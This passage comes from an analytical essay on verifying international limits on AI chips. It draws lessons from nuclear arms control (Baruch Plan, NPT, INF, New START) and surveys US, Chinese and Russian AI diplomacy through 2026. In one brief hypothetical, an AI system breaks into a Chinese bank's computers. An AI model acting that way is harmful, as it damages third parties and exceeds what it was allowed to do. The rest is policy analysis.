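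China might accept the same checks if they applied to both countries, but it would still have to trust the chips. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and a buyer can't easily prove that none of them has a hidden function. Baker and colleagues list scanning a finished chip to confirm that it matches its published design as an unsolved problem. American officials, in turn, would hardly rely on a Huawei chip for accurate reports on Chinese training runs.

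A separate monitoring device would be easier for both sides to trust. It can be much simpler than an AI chip, so experts from both countries could study the design, choose units at random and take them apart. If each government also built its own network tap and placed it on the same cable, neither would have to rely on the other's device. Each would still need to make sure that the rival's tap sent only the agreed results out of the building.

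Both governments will worry more about devices that can also stop a chip from working. FlexHEG's self-destructing enclosure is meant to deter tampering, but Chinese officials could easily see it as the kill switch they suspected in the H20. Baker and colleagues suggest that any device that can enforce the rules should act only when several parties agree. Beijing could more easily accept a version that only reported tampering, although a cheat would still have a working chip.

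## What nuclear inspection shows about rivals accepting monitors

Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent for rivals checking each other's use of a dangerous technology. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946. They accepted satellite monitoring in 1972 and let each other's inspectors into missile bases in 1988. Neither the United States nor Russia has inspected the other's bases since 2020.

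### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report for the State Department. They assumed that inspections alone would fail, because a country with its own uranium plants could switch them from making fuel for electricity to making material for bombs. They proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, while countries ran their own power stations on fuel it supplied. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would hold them all if the system collapsed. A shared AI project could spread its data centres for the same reason, since a host country might seize the machines.

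Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American government's version to the United Nations that June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, inspect and license the rest, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Baruch argued that if only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, the sight of one in anyone else's hands would be "an unambiguous danger signal". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working.

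The Acheson–Lilienthal report deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that Washington distrusted Moscow, according to *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history. Baruch added penalties for violations and insisted that no Security Council member be able to veto them.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. They would have six months from the start to pass laws punishing violations, according to the newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. The Security Council veto would stay. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have had to destroy them before anyone checked whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories while the United States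 still had its bombs.

Soviet diplomats later moved a little towards inspection, at least on paper. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, after the Americans had attacked the Soviet proposals for omitting control. At the end of the year, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented the plan's adoption. Two years later Soviet negotiators still insisted on a ban before they would discuss quotas for atomic production.

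### Why international control failed

Both governments had strong reasons to want the plan to fail. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe.

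The first stage of Baruch's plan included a survey of the world's uranium, which would have revealed Soviet secrets while requiring the United States to give up very little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that Moscow's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch was asking Moscow to give up both first. If Beijing had to declare its AI chips before Washington gave up anything, it would similarly lose one of its few advantages, outsiders' ignorance of how many it has.

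American officials also worried too little about an arms race. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good enough uranium to build a bomb soon, and the United States was secretly trying to corner the world's high-grade supply. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Denying rivals advanced chips may not work for long either, although such chips are much harder to make than uranium is to find.

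The Acheson–Lilienthal planners had also relied on a technology that didn't work. They hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in a substance that would make it useless for bombs but still good for power stations. Other scientists criticised the idea almost at once, and Baruch himself told the United Nations that the public had overestimated it. Several proposals for monitoring AI also depend on devices that engineers have yet to build.

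The dispute over the veto probably mattered less than Baruch thought. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if one country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including go to war, regardless of the Security Council's rules. MIRI's draft avoids this dispute by giving both the United States and China a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal military strength might have made a bargain easier to reach, but they also warn against concluding much from a single case. Still, the episode shows that a frightened government can adopt a radical plan. Less than a year after Hiroshima, official American policy was to hand the world's dangerous nuclear plants to an international body. The support was shallow, though, and Baruch's team lost interest in international control once Moscow rejected its terms.

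### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments came closest to central control of nuclear technology with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which the most powerful ones exempted themselves. The treaty, which took effect in 1970, lets the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament.

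The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a system called safeguards to check whether countries without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise not to build them. Each country reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect whether a country has diverted a "significant quantity", which is roughly what it would need for a first bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

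The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect only those civilian sites in the five recognised nuclear powers that their governments have offered. The United States, Russia and China have never let it check their weapons. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" would require the United States and China to accept the kind of inspection that Japan and Brazil accept now.

Nuclear safeguards have had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency was inspecting its declared sites, and inspectors learned its full extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more access to undeclared places in countries that accept it. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan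 and Israel never joined the treaty. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials expected in the 1960s.

### From satellites to inspectors

In the 1972 SALT I agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers and missile defences. Neither would admit inspectors. Each counted the other's weapons with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

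Negotiators therefore limited things that a satellite could count, such as missile silos, submarines and large radars. They left out the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites couldn't see, and both countries went on to add thousands. A treaty that limited chips but not algorithms could similarly give developers more reason to get better results from the chips they were allowed.

Inspectors finally gained access under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Because the ban was complete, any such missile that inspectors found after that would have been a clear violation, much as Baruch had hoped with nuclear plants.

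Each country could also station up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. The Americans went to Votkinsk, in the Urals, where the factory had made a banned missile and still made a similar one that was permitted. They could measure large vehicles leaving the factory and examine some of their contents, but they had no general right to inspect the inside of the factory. Inspectors could watch the gates of a chip factory in much the same way, though chips are far smaller than missiles and leave in far greater numbers.

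| Agreement | What each side could check | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Silos, submarines and large radars, by satellite | None |
| INF (1987) | Missile bases, and the gates of one factory | 20 short-notice visits a year, later 15 and then 10 |
| START (1991) | Long-range missiles, bombers and their bases | More than 600 by American inspectors in 15 years |
| New START (2010) | The same, and the exact number of warheads on a chosen missile | 18 a year |

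Since 1946, both countries had built thousands of warheads and put many of them on submarines that were hard to find, so neither could win a war just by learning where the other's missiles were. Satellites had already revealed most of what inspectors would see. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and was far more willing than earlier Soviet leaders to let foreigners in. Each side could also make the same number of visits to the other.

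American officials had demanded the right to inspect suspicious sites anywhere and at any time, but backed away in 1987 when Moscow seemed ready to agree. American intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. Washington might also reconsider if Beijing accepted a proposal for full access to data centres.

New START, which took effect in 2011, was the first treaty to let inspectors directly count the warheads on a missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The United States and Russia told each other how many warheads they had at each base. Inspectors at a base received the figure for every missile there, chose one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this ten times a year. If a tenth of the missiles carried more warheads than declared, and inspectors chose at random, they would have a 65% chance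 of finding at least one such missile in ten counts.

The State Department reported in its *New START Treaty Implementation Update* that the United States and Russia each used their full allowance of 18 inspection visits in the treaty's first year. They also exchanged more than 2,300 notifications about their weapons in a little over a year.

### The end of New START

Both countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to restart them. In February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data. The United States then withheld its own data. Russia's conditions for returning included an end to American support for Ukraine, a demand unrelated to how well the inspections worked.

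American intelligence could still detect large changes without inspectors. The U.S. Department of State expressed high confidence in its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads and might have slightly exceeded it for part of the year. The department did not conclude that this threatened American security, since a few extra warheads hardly matter to a country that already has more than a thousand. A small breach might matter much more under an AI treaty, because a thousand hidden H100s could exceed MIRI's training limit in a month.

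Moscow offered to keep to New START's limits for another year without any verification. Washington never accepted the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day President Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). Six months later there were still no talks. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), quoted a source as saying that Moscow saw no point in further proposals.

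Trump also wants China to take part, but Beijing refuses to negotiate limits while its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In 2024 it suspended nuclear talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says Russia and China now treat arms control as part of their wider relations with Washington, whereas American and Soviet negotiators mostly kept it separate. If they treated chip monitoring the same way, a dispute over Taiwan could end the monitoring even if nobody had cheated.

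The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but mentioned no limits or inspections. Putin said it would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no reason yet to speak of renewed arms control talks, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026). Daryl Kimball notes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

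The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's territory soon. One of its researchers has proposed relying on satellites again, with governments cooperating to make their missiles and bombers easier to count from space. The same approach could be used to count the largest data centres, but not to find out what their chips are doing.

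### Are chips like uranium?

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks the comparison with nuclear controls is useful, partly because the supply chain for AI chips is concentrated. Belfield finds that each nuclear-related good on an international export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. On this measure, chips should be easier to control than nuclear material. Belfield adds that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread across many sites reduced the need for huge data centres.

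Critics argue that a chip's use is harder to verify than uranium's. Uranium in large quantities is useful mainly for electricity and bombs, which need different material. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to less than 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. The same chip can help design a medicine or a weapon, and nothing about the chip shows which. One critic, who had advised the American government on its chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to block only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. The nearest substitute may be the slow links between groups of chips described earlier, which are meant to prevent training, much as denaturing nuclear fuel is meant to make it unsuitable for weapons.

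Large AI projects are fairly easy to detect because they use so much electricity. A centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for a bomb each year needs well under a megawatt, while 30,000 hidden H100s would need about 42 megawatts. However, nuclear material gives off radiation and leaves traces that inspectors can collect by wiping a wall with a cloth, and a nuclear test shakes the ground. A secret training run leaves no comparable evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that nuclear developments are easier to verify from outside.

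Chips also become outdated, whereas uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. This partly helps inspectors. Suppose China hid 300,000 H100s out of 2 million and its declared stock then grew 2.5-fold a year. After three years, the hidden chips would fall from 15% of its computing power to about 1%. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, those chips could by then do work that once required 27 times as many. The IAEA can still count in kilograms because the amount of material needed for a bomb has changed fairly little, but a limit on chips would need frequent revision. Governments might have to renegotiate it almost every year, and each negotiation would give them another chance to withdraw.

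Private companies own most AI chips, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. Zaidi and Dafoe list this among the reasons to be careful with the analogy. But inspectors already enter private businesses, which weakens the objection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and includes the United States, China and Russia, lets an international body inspect commercial chemical plants. Members can also demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

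An inspector can recognise some violations involving chips as easily as a banned missile. If a treaty required countries to register every large cluster, an unregistered one would be a breach whatever its owner was using it for. A forbidden training run on registered chips is harder to recognise because inspectors have to understand what the chips are computing. None of the American–Soviet treaties required that kind of understanding. Inspectors counted warheads under covers that hid their design, and they did not need to know the other side's military plans.

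Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in how much a country gains from having more. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. A government might therefore find it much harder to accept a fixed limit on chips than a limit of 1,550 warheads.

### What rivals accepted and refused

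Washington and Moscow let each other count large objects at declared sites. They accepted equal numbers of visits, inspectors from the rival's government, and treaties that either could leave. They did not accept a central authority that owned the dangerous technology, penalties they couldn't veto, or inspectors who could go anywhere. Moscow also refused to reveal its secrets until Washington disarmed, which Washington refused to do until it had seen them.

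A register of chips, with an equal number of visits to each country's declared data centres, would therefore require a kind of monitoring that Washington and Moscow have accepted for their nuclear weapons but Beijing never has. A single AI project that owned the most powerful machines would be much closer to the Baruch Plan. Inspecting the computations run on military chips would be more intrusive than any inspection these governments have allowed at their nuclear bases.

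This record gives even less reason to think that rivals would accept limits on domestic repression. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, thought the United States might get the Soviet Union to liberalise in return for information about the atomic bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a complete misunderstanding of what Soviet leaders wanted. Amodei's coalition offers a similar exchange, with chips in place of atomic secrets. The Soviet Union did promise to respect human rights in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, but the act provided for no inspectors, and the Soviet government then imprisoned citizens who tried to monitor its compliance.

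## What Washington, Beijing and Moscow have accepted so far

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. American officials say the two presidents also agreed that people must be involved in major military actions. But neither government has offered to let the other count its AI chips, and Russia is not a party to these agreements.

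### What Washington rejects

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI". The administration has kept to this position. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 scientists to a panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with China and Russia in favour and the United States against. After Washington agreed to talks with Beijing that September, Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

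President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for all AI, including ordinary chatbots. Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management.

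Trump was making two objections. The first is to international officials writing rules for American companies. That would rule out a global agency, and probably the technical body in MIRI's draft, but not necessarily a treaty under which the United States and China inspected each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after 1987. The second is to anything that slows American AI, whoever makes the rules. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This second objection applies to any limit on computing power, but much less to a register of chips, because counting chips doesn't slow them down.

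Trump is open to some forms of verification. The day before Kratsios spoke in 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". That ban, the Biological Weapons Convention, has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added them, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors could learn the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories and might still miss violations.

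Trump did not explain what information the AI would examine or who would run it. If it relied on satellite pictures, trade records and scientific papers, it could work without anyone's permission but would miss most of what happens inside laboratories. To do better, it would need data that governments and companies keep private, and Washington would face the same objections it raised in 2001. Monitoring AI chips raises the same difficulty, so the proposal would be a useful test of how much access the United States would give in order to get access to others. However, the proposal only covers using AI to check on weapons, so it would not open American AI to monitoring.

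At home, the administration has become more willing to control AI. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Yet that month the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI at first limited the release of a new model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

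American officials can already examine a powerful model before the public gets it, and can delay its release. American companies would therefore have to change little under a treaty that required such examinations, but the administration would have to change a great deal. In early November it was still refusing to tell even Americans how the framework works, according to The Information.

### What Beijing asks for

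China's government favours international rules on AI, but the rules it proposes would leave each government in charge of AI in its own territory. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asked countries to respect one another's sovereignty and opposed technological barriers, by which Beijing means measures such as American chip controls. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 gives the United Nations the central role and encourages governments to test AI systems for risks and share information about threats. It also calls for more data centres and for helping poorer countries get computing power. The plan does not limit computing power or create a system for one country to inspect another.

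When China published the plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. It would coordinate rules and spread the benefits of AI, so it would resemble a development agency more than a body of inspectors. It would still give Beijing a leading role in writing standards, which is one reason for Washington to dislike it.

Washington and Beijing have begun to compete for members. In August 2026 reporters asked China's foreign ministry about an American plan to write to members of Washington's AI partnership, telling them they could not also join "duplicative initiatives". The ministry's spokesman, Lin Jian, replied that countries could choose their own partners and should respect one another's "digital sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). Digital sovereignty usually means a government's right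 to control the data, networks and technology on its territory. A government that takes this seriously could still invite inspectors in, since consent is also an exercise of sovereignty, but it would want to approve each visit and be able to end the arrangement.

China has accepted hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but during the 1990s talks on a nuclear test ban, its negotiators tried to make inspections hard to start. The resulting treaty, which has never taken effect, would allow an inspection only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council voted for it.

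Chinese scholars have explained why secrecy can matter more to the weaker side. In a chapter of *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016), Wu Riqiang argued that China keeps the size of its nuclear arsenal vague because an enemy that doesn't know how many weapons there are can't be sure of destroying them all. Beijing also benefits from outsiders' uncertainty about its chips, although the comparison is imperfect because no one plans to win a war by destroying all of China's data centres.

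Chinese computer scientists have been more open to inspection. In September 2024 Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and others convened a group of Chinese and Western researchers in Venice. The group called for research on verification, so that states could eventually check one another's declarations of large training runs through audits, software records and features built into chips. The November 2026 paper on verification, written by Chinese and Western researchers, takes this further. None of these researchers can commit the Chinese government, although some of the Chinese scientists at such meetings also advise it.

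Even if Xi signed an agreement, Chinese officials would have to enforce it against companies they want to succeed. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that China's AI laws do little to protect the public and mainly signal to the industry that the state supports its growth. She expects regulators to be lenient and warns that this could lead to accidents. A city government that had paid for a data centre would have a similar reason to leave some of its chips out of a national register, especially if declared chips had to stand idle.

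China's central government can secure compliance when it cares enough. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, and even companies that badly needed chips held off. To get the same compliance with a chip treaty, Beijing would have to make officials' careers depend on accurate chip declarations as well as on economic growth. Foreign inspectors could help Beijing by finding chips that local officials had hidden from it.

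The Chinese state also examines models before release. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register most chatbots before offering them to the public. Much of the testing is for forbidden political content, so American and Chinese officials could mean quite different things by "AI safety".

### Beijing in May, Washington in September

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither side offered a way to verify compliance.

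*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to open a new round of talks on AI safety during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. In an assessment published ten days later, Fudan University (2026) said that the visit had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising.

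Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought Xi mainly wanted time. Their *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* describes a Chinese government with economic problems at home that hoped to extend the trade truce and prevent new American tariffs and export controls. If talks on AI were meant to help with that, they had limited success. Washington tightened its chip controls in November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen.

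Chow reports that former American officials who supported the talks also expected them to give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities in AI. That argument is sensible in Washington, but it would give a Chinese official who read it a reason to say as little as possible. In late July Lin Jian said only that China was willing to carry out what the presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

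The United States made the first concrete proposal. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and suggested that each government notify the other of any AI incident serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The American side had also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen.

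Xi arrived at the White House a few days later. The Chinese account, as Stan (2026) describes it in *‘Always under human control’*, has Xi proposing to continue the dialogue and to prevent the misuse of AI together. By the end of the visit Beijing had accepted the incident channel. The two governments published nearly identical sentences, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side:

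| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A channel between the two countries | A channel between the two countries |

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The difference is harmless, but it shows that each government wrote its own version of the agreement. That could matter more if they disagreed about a word such as "incident".

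Neither government defined an incident, and it was unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also announced no deadline for giving an alert and no office to receive it. A 1988 US-Soviet agreement on missile tests was much more precise. It required each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of a launch, with the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads would land.

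AI incidents are harder to define because they are unplanned. Suppose an American company found that one of its systems had broken into a Chinese bank's computers. The company might need days to establish what had happened before it told Washington, which would then have to decide whether to tell Beijing. Admitting the break-in would reveal a weakness in the company's controls and perhaps in the bank's. If American officials kept quiet and the Chinese found the break-in themselves, they might mistake it for a deliberate attack. The channel is meant to prevent such mistakes, and it could do so without inspectors.

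The AI channel will work only if calls are answered. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The memorandum would help with the problem of unanswered calls, though it is separate from the AI channel.

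ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It also quotes Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make the relationship depend less on the two presidents. That would help any agreement on chips, which would have to outlast both of them. Chinese officials called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

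### Shenzhen in November

Before leaving for Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to help the two governments avoid misunderstandings, The Straits Times reported. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. Officials can compare testing methods without showing each other any models. If both governments used the same test for, say, the ability to design a pathogen, they would at least mean the same thing when they called a model dangerous. A treaty that limited what models could do would need such tests.

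Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. In the same interview he described a narrower promise, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and then an even narrower one, that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

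The first of these versions would require a person to take part whenever AI helped to choose a target. Under the last, a general could approve an offensive and leave every later decision to machines. Bessent did not define a major action or say how much involvement is required. It could be as little as the 20 seconds that analysts reportedly spent on each of Lavender's targets.

The Chinese account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It does not mention a promise about military operations. Xi may well have made one, since it fits the promise on nuclear weapons in 2024, but American diplomats would have no published Chinese text to cite if they wanted to hold Beijing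 to Bessent's wording. Nine months earlier, at a summit in Spain, both countries had declined to sign a declaration on military AI that about 35 others supported.

China's record on autonomous weapons shows how much a ban depends on its definitions. Its diplomats have supported banning weapons they call "unacceptable", but only weapons that meet strict criteria qualify, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so banning it would restrict armies very little.

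Even the strict version of the Shenzhen promise would not address the main concern of someone worried about entrenched rule. It requires a human being, so a dictator giving orders to a robot army would meet the condition. Bessent described the promise as concerning military operations and did not say whether it would apply to armed police putting down a protest.

The presidents also agreed to write an "action plan" for US-China relations, according to Xinhua, and Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy among the areas for more cooperation. Neither that report nor Bessent's account mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue, although both governments had expected an exchange in November. Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained by 28 November how the military promise would work, and neither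 appears to have announced anything more about it since.

The three meetings produced a dialogue, an incident channel and a promise about military operations, though only the American side has described the promise. The governments have not set a threshold for an alert or named staff to handle one. They have not agreed to any inspections or to any limits on computing power or model capabilities. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will also have tariff cuts and the trade truce to settle. The United States, as host, has asked the G20 to stay out of governing AI.

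### Russia at the UN and among the BRICS

Russia's government talks about AI mainly in terms of independence from the West. Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and added that it would be undesirable for anyone to have a monopoly. Since then the United States and China have moved far ahead of Russia. Putin now emphasises that Russia needs its own language models and must not depend on foreign ones.

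Russia's diplomats want international rules that no foreign authority could enforce. When the UN Security Council first debated AI, in July 2023, the Russian delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy, opposed any supranational body to oversee the technology. He also called it unacceptable for one country to apply its own rules beyond its borders, and said that agreements were possible only through equal dialogue among sovereign states. Washington also opposes a supranational body, although each government would suspect the other of trying to avoid scrutiny.

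Russia has endorsed broader principles together with China. In July 2025, the BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies that includes both countries, issued a statement on AI governance from Rio de Janeiro. The members agreed that the United Nations should have the central role, defended each country's right to regulate AI in its own way, and called for poorer countries to have fair access to the technology, but they did not create any inspections. Putin has also promoted a network of AI associations from BRICS and other countries, which would work on research and common approaches to regulation.

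Russia has been firmer on autonomous weapons. It says that existing humanitarian law is enough and that each state should decide how its commanders keep control of their weapons. In its view, phrases such as "meaningful human control" politicise the discussion. Russia was one of four countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on these weapons in December 2023, and one of three in 2024. The United States joined the opponents in 2025.

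On 21 November 2026, two days after the Shenzhen summit, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin developing rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The conference works by consensus, so Russia could have blocked the decision but did not. Experts have two years to write a text. The governments left open whether the rules would be binding, which both Russia and the United States have resisted, The Science Diplomat reported that month. Russia is also at war with Ukraine, and both armies use drones that need less and less human help to find targets, so Russia is unlikely to give up such weapons before Ukraine does.

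Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, in what Trump had called a "historic trilateral meeting", according to Europa Press' *Trump rechaza cualquier "regulación globalista" sobre la IA* (2026). The three leaders promised to talk about nuclear risks. The AI dialogue and the incident channel still include only Washington and Beijing. If a Russian AI system caused an accident in an American power grid, Washington and Moscow could not use that channel to discuss it.

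### Could a regime do without Russia?

Russia has so few chips that it would make little difference to the balance between the two leaders. Nobody has a reliable figure, but suppose that it holds one in every thousand of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 17,000. At 40% of capacity, these would need

$$\frac{10^{26}}{17{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 170 \text{ days}$$

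for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The roughly 12 million in the United States could together do as much computation in six hours. An agreement meant to stop America or China from getting far ahead could therefore begin without Moscow, and two governments would find it easier to negotiate than three.

An agreement like MIRI's, which tries to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, could not ignore Russia for long, because the same 17,000 chips would exceed its limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than two days. MIRI's draft would deny chips to countries outside the agreement. Beijing's cooperation would then matter more than Moscow's, because most of Russia's advanced processors now pass through China.

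Russia could also become a hiding place for chips. If an agreement covered only the chips on American and Chinese territory, a company from either country could put undeclared chips in a Siberian data centre, where electricity is cheap and cooling is easy. To guard against this, Washington and Beijing could require each other to declare the chips that their companies own or use abroad, but they would have no right to send anyone to Russia to check.

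The choice of institution would affect Russia's power over the outcome. China and Russia both want the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. If the Security Council had to punish violations, Moscow could veto any punishment, as it could have under the rules Gromyko wanted for atomic energy in 1946. In a two-member council like the one in MIRI's draft, Russia would have no vote. Russia therefore has good reason to prefer the UN, and Washington has good reason to avoid it.

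An agreement without Russia would do nothing for Russian citizens unless it also kept chips from their government.

### From alerts to inspections

The three governments' public statements and conduct can be put in order, from the least intrusive step to the most:

| Step | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI risks | Taken, with China | Taken, with the United States | Taken only in larger groups, such as the UN and BRICS |
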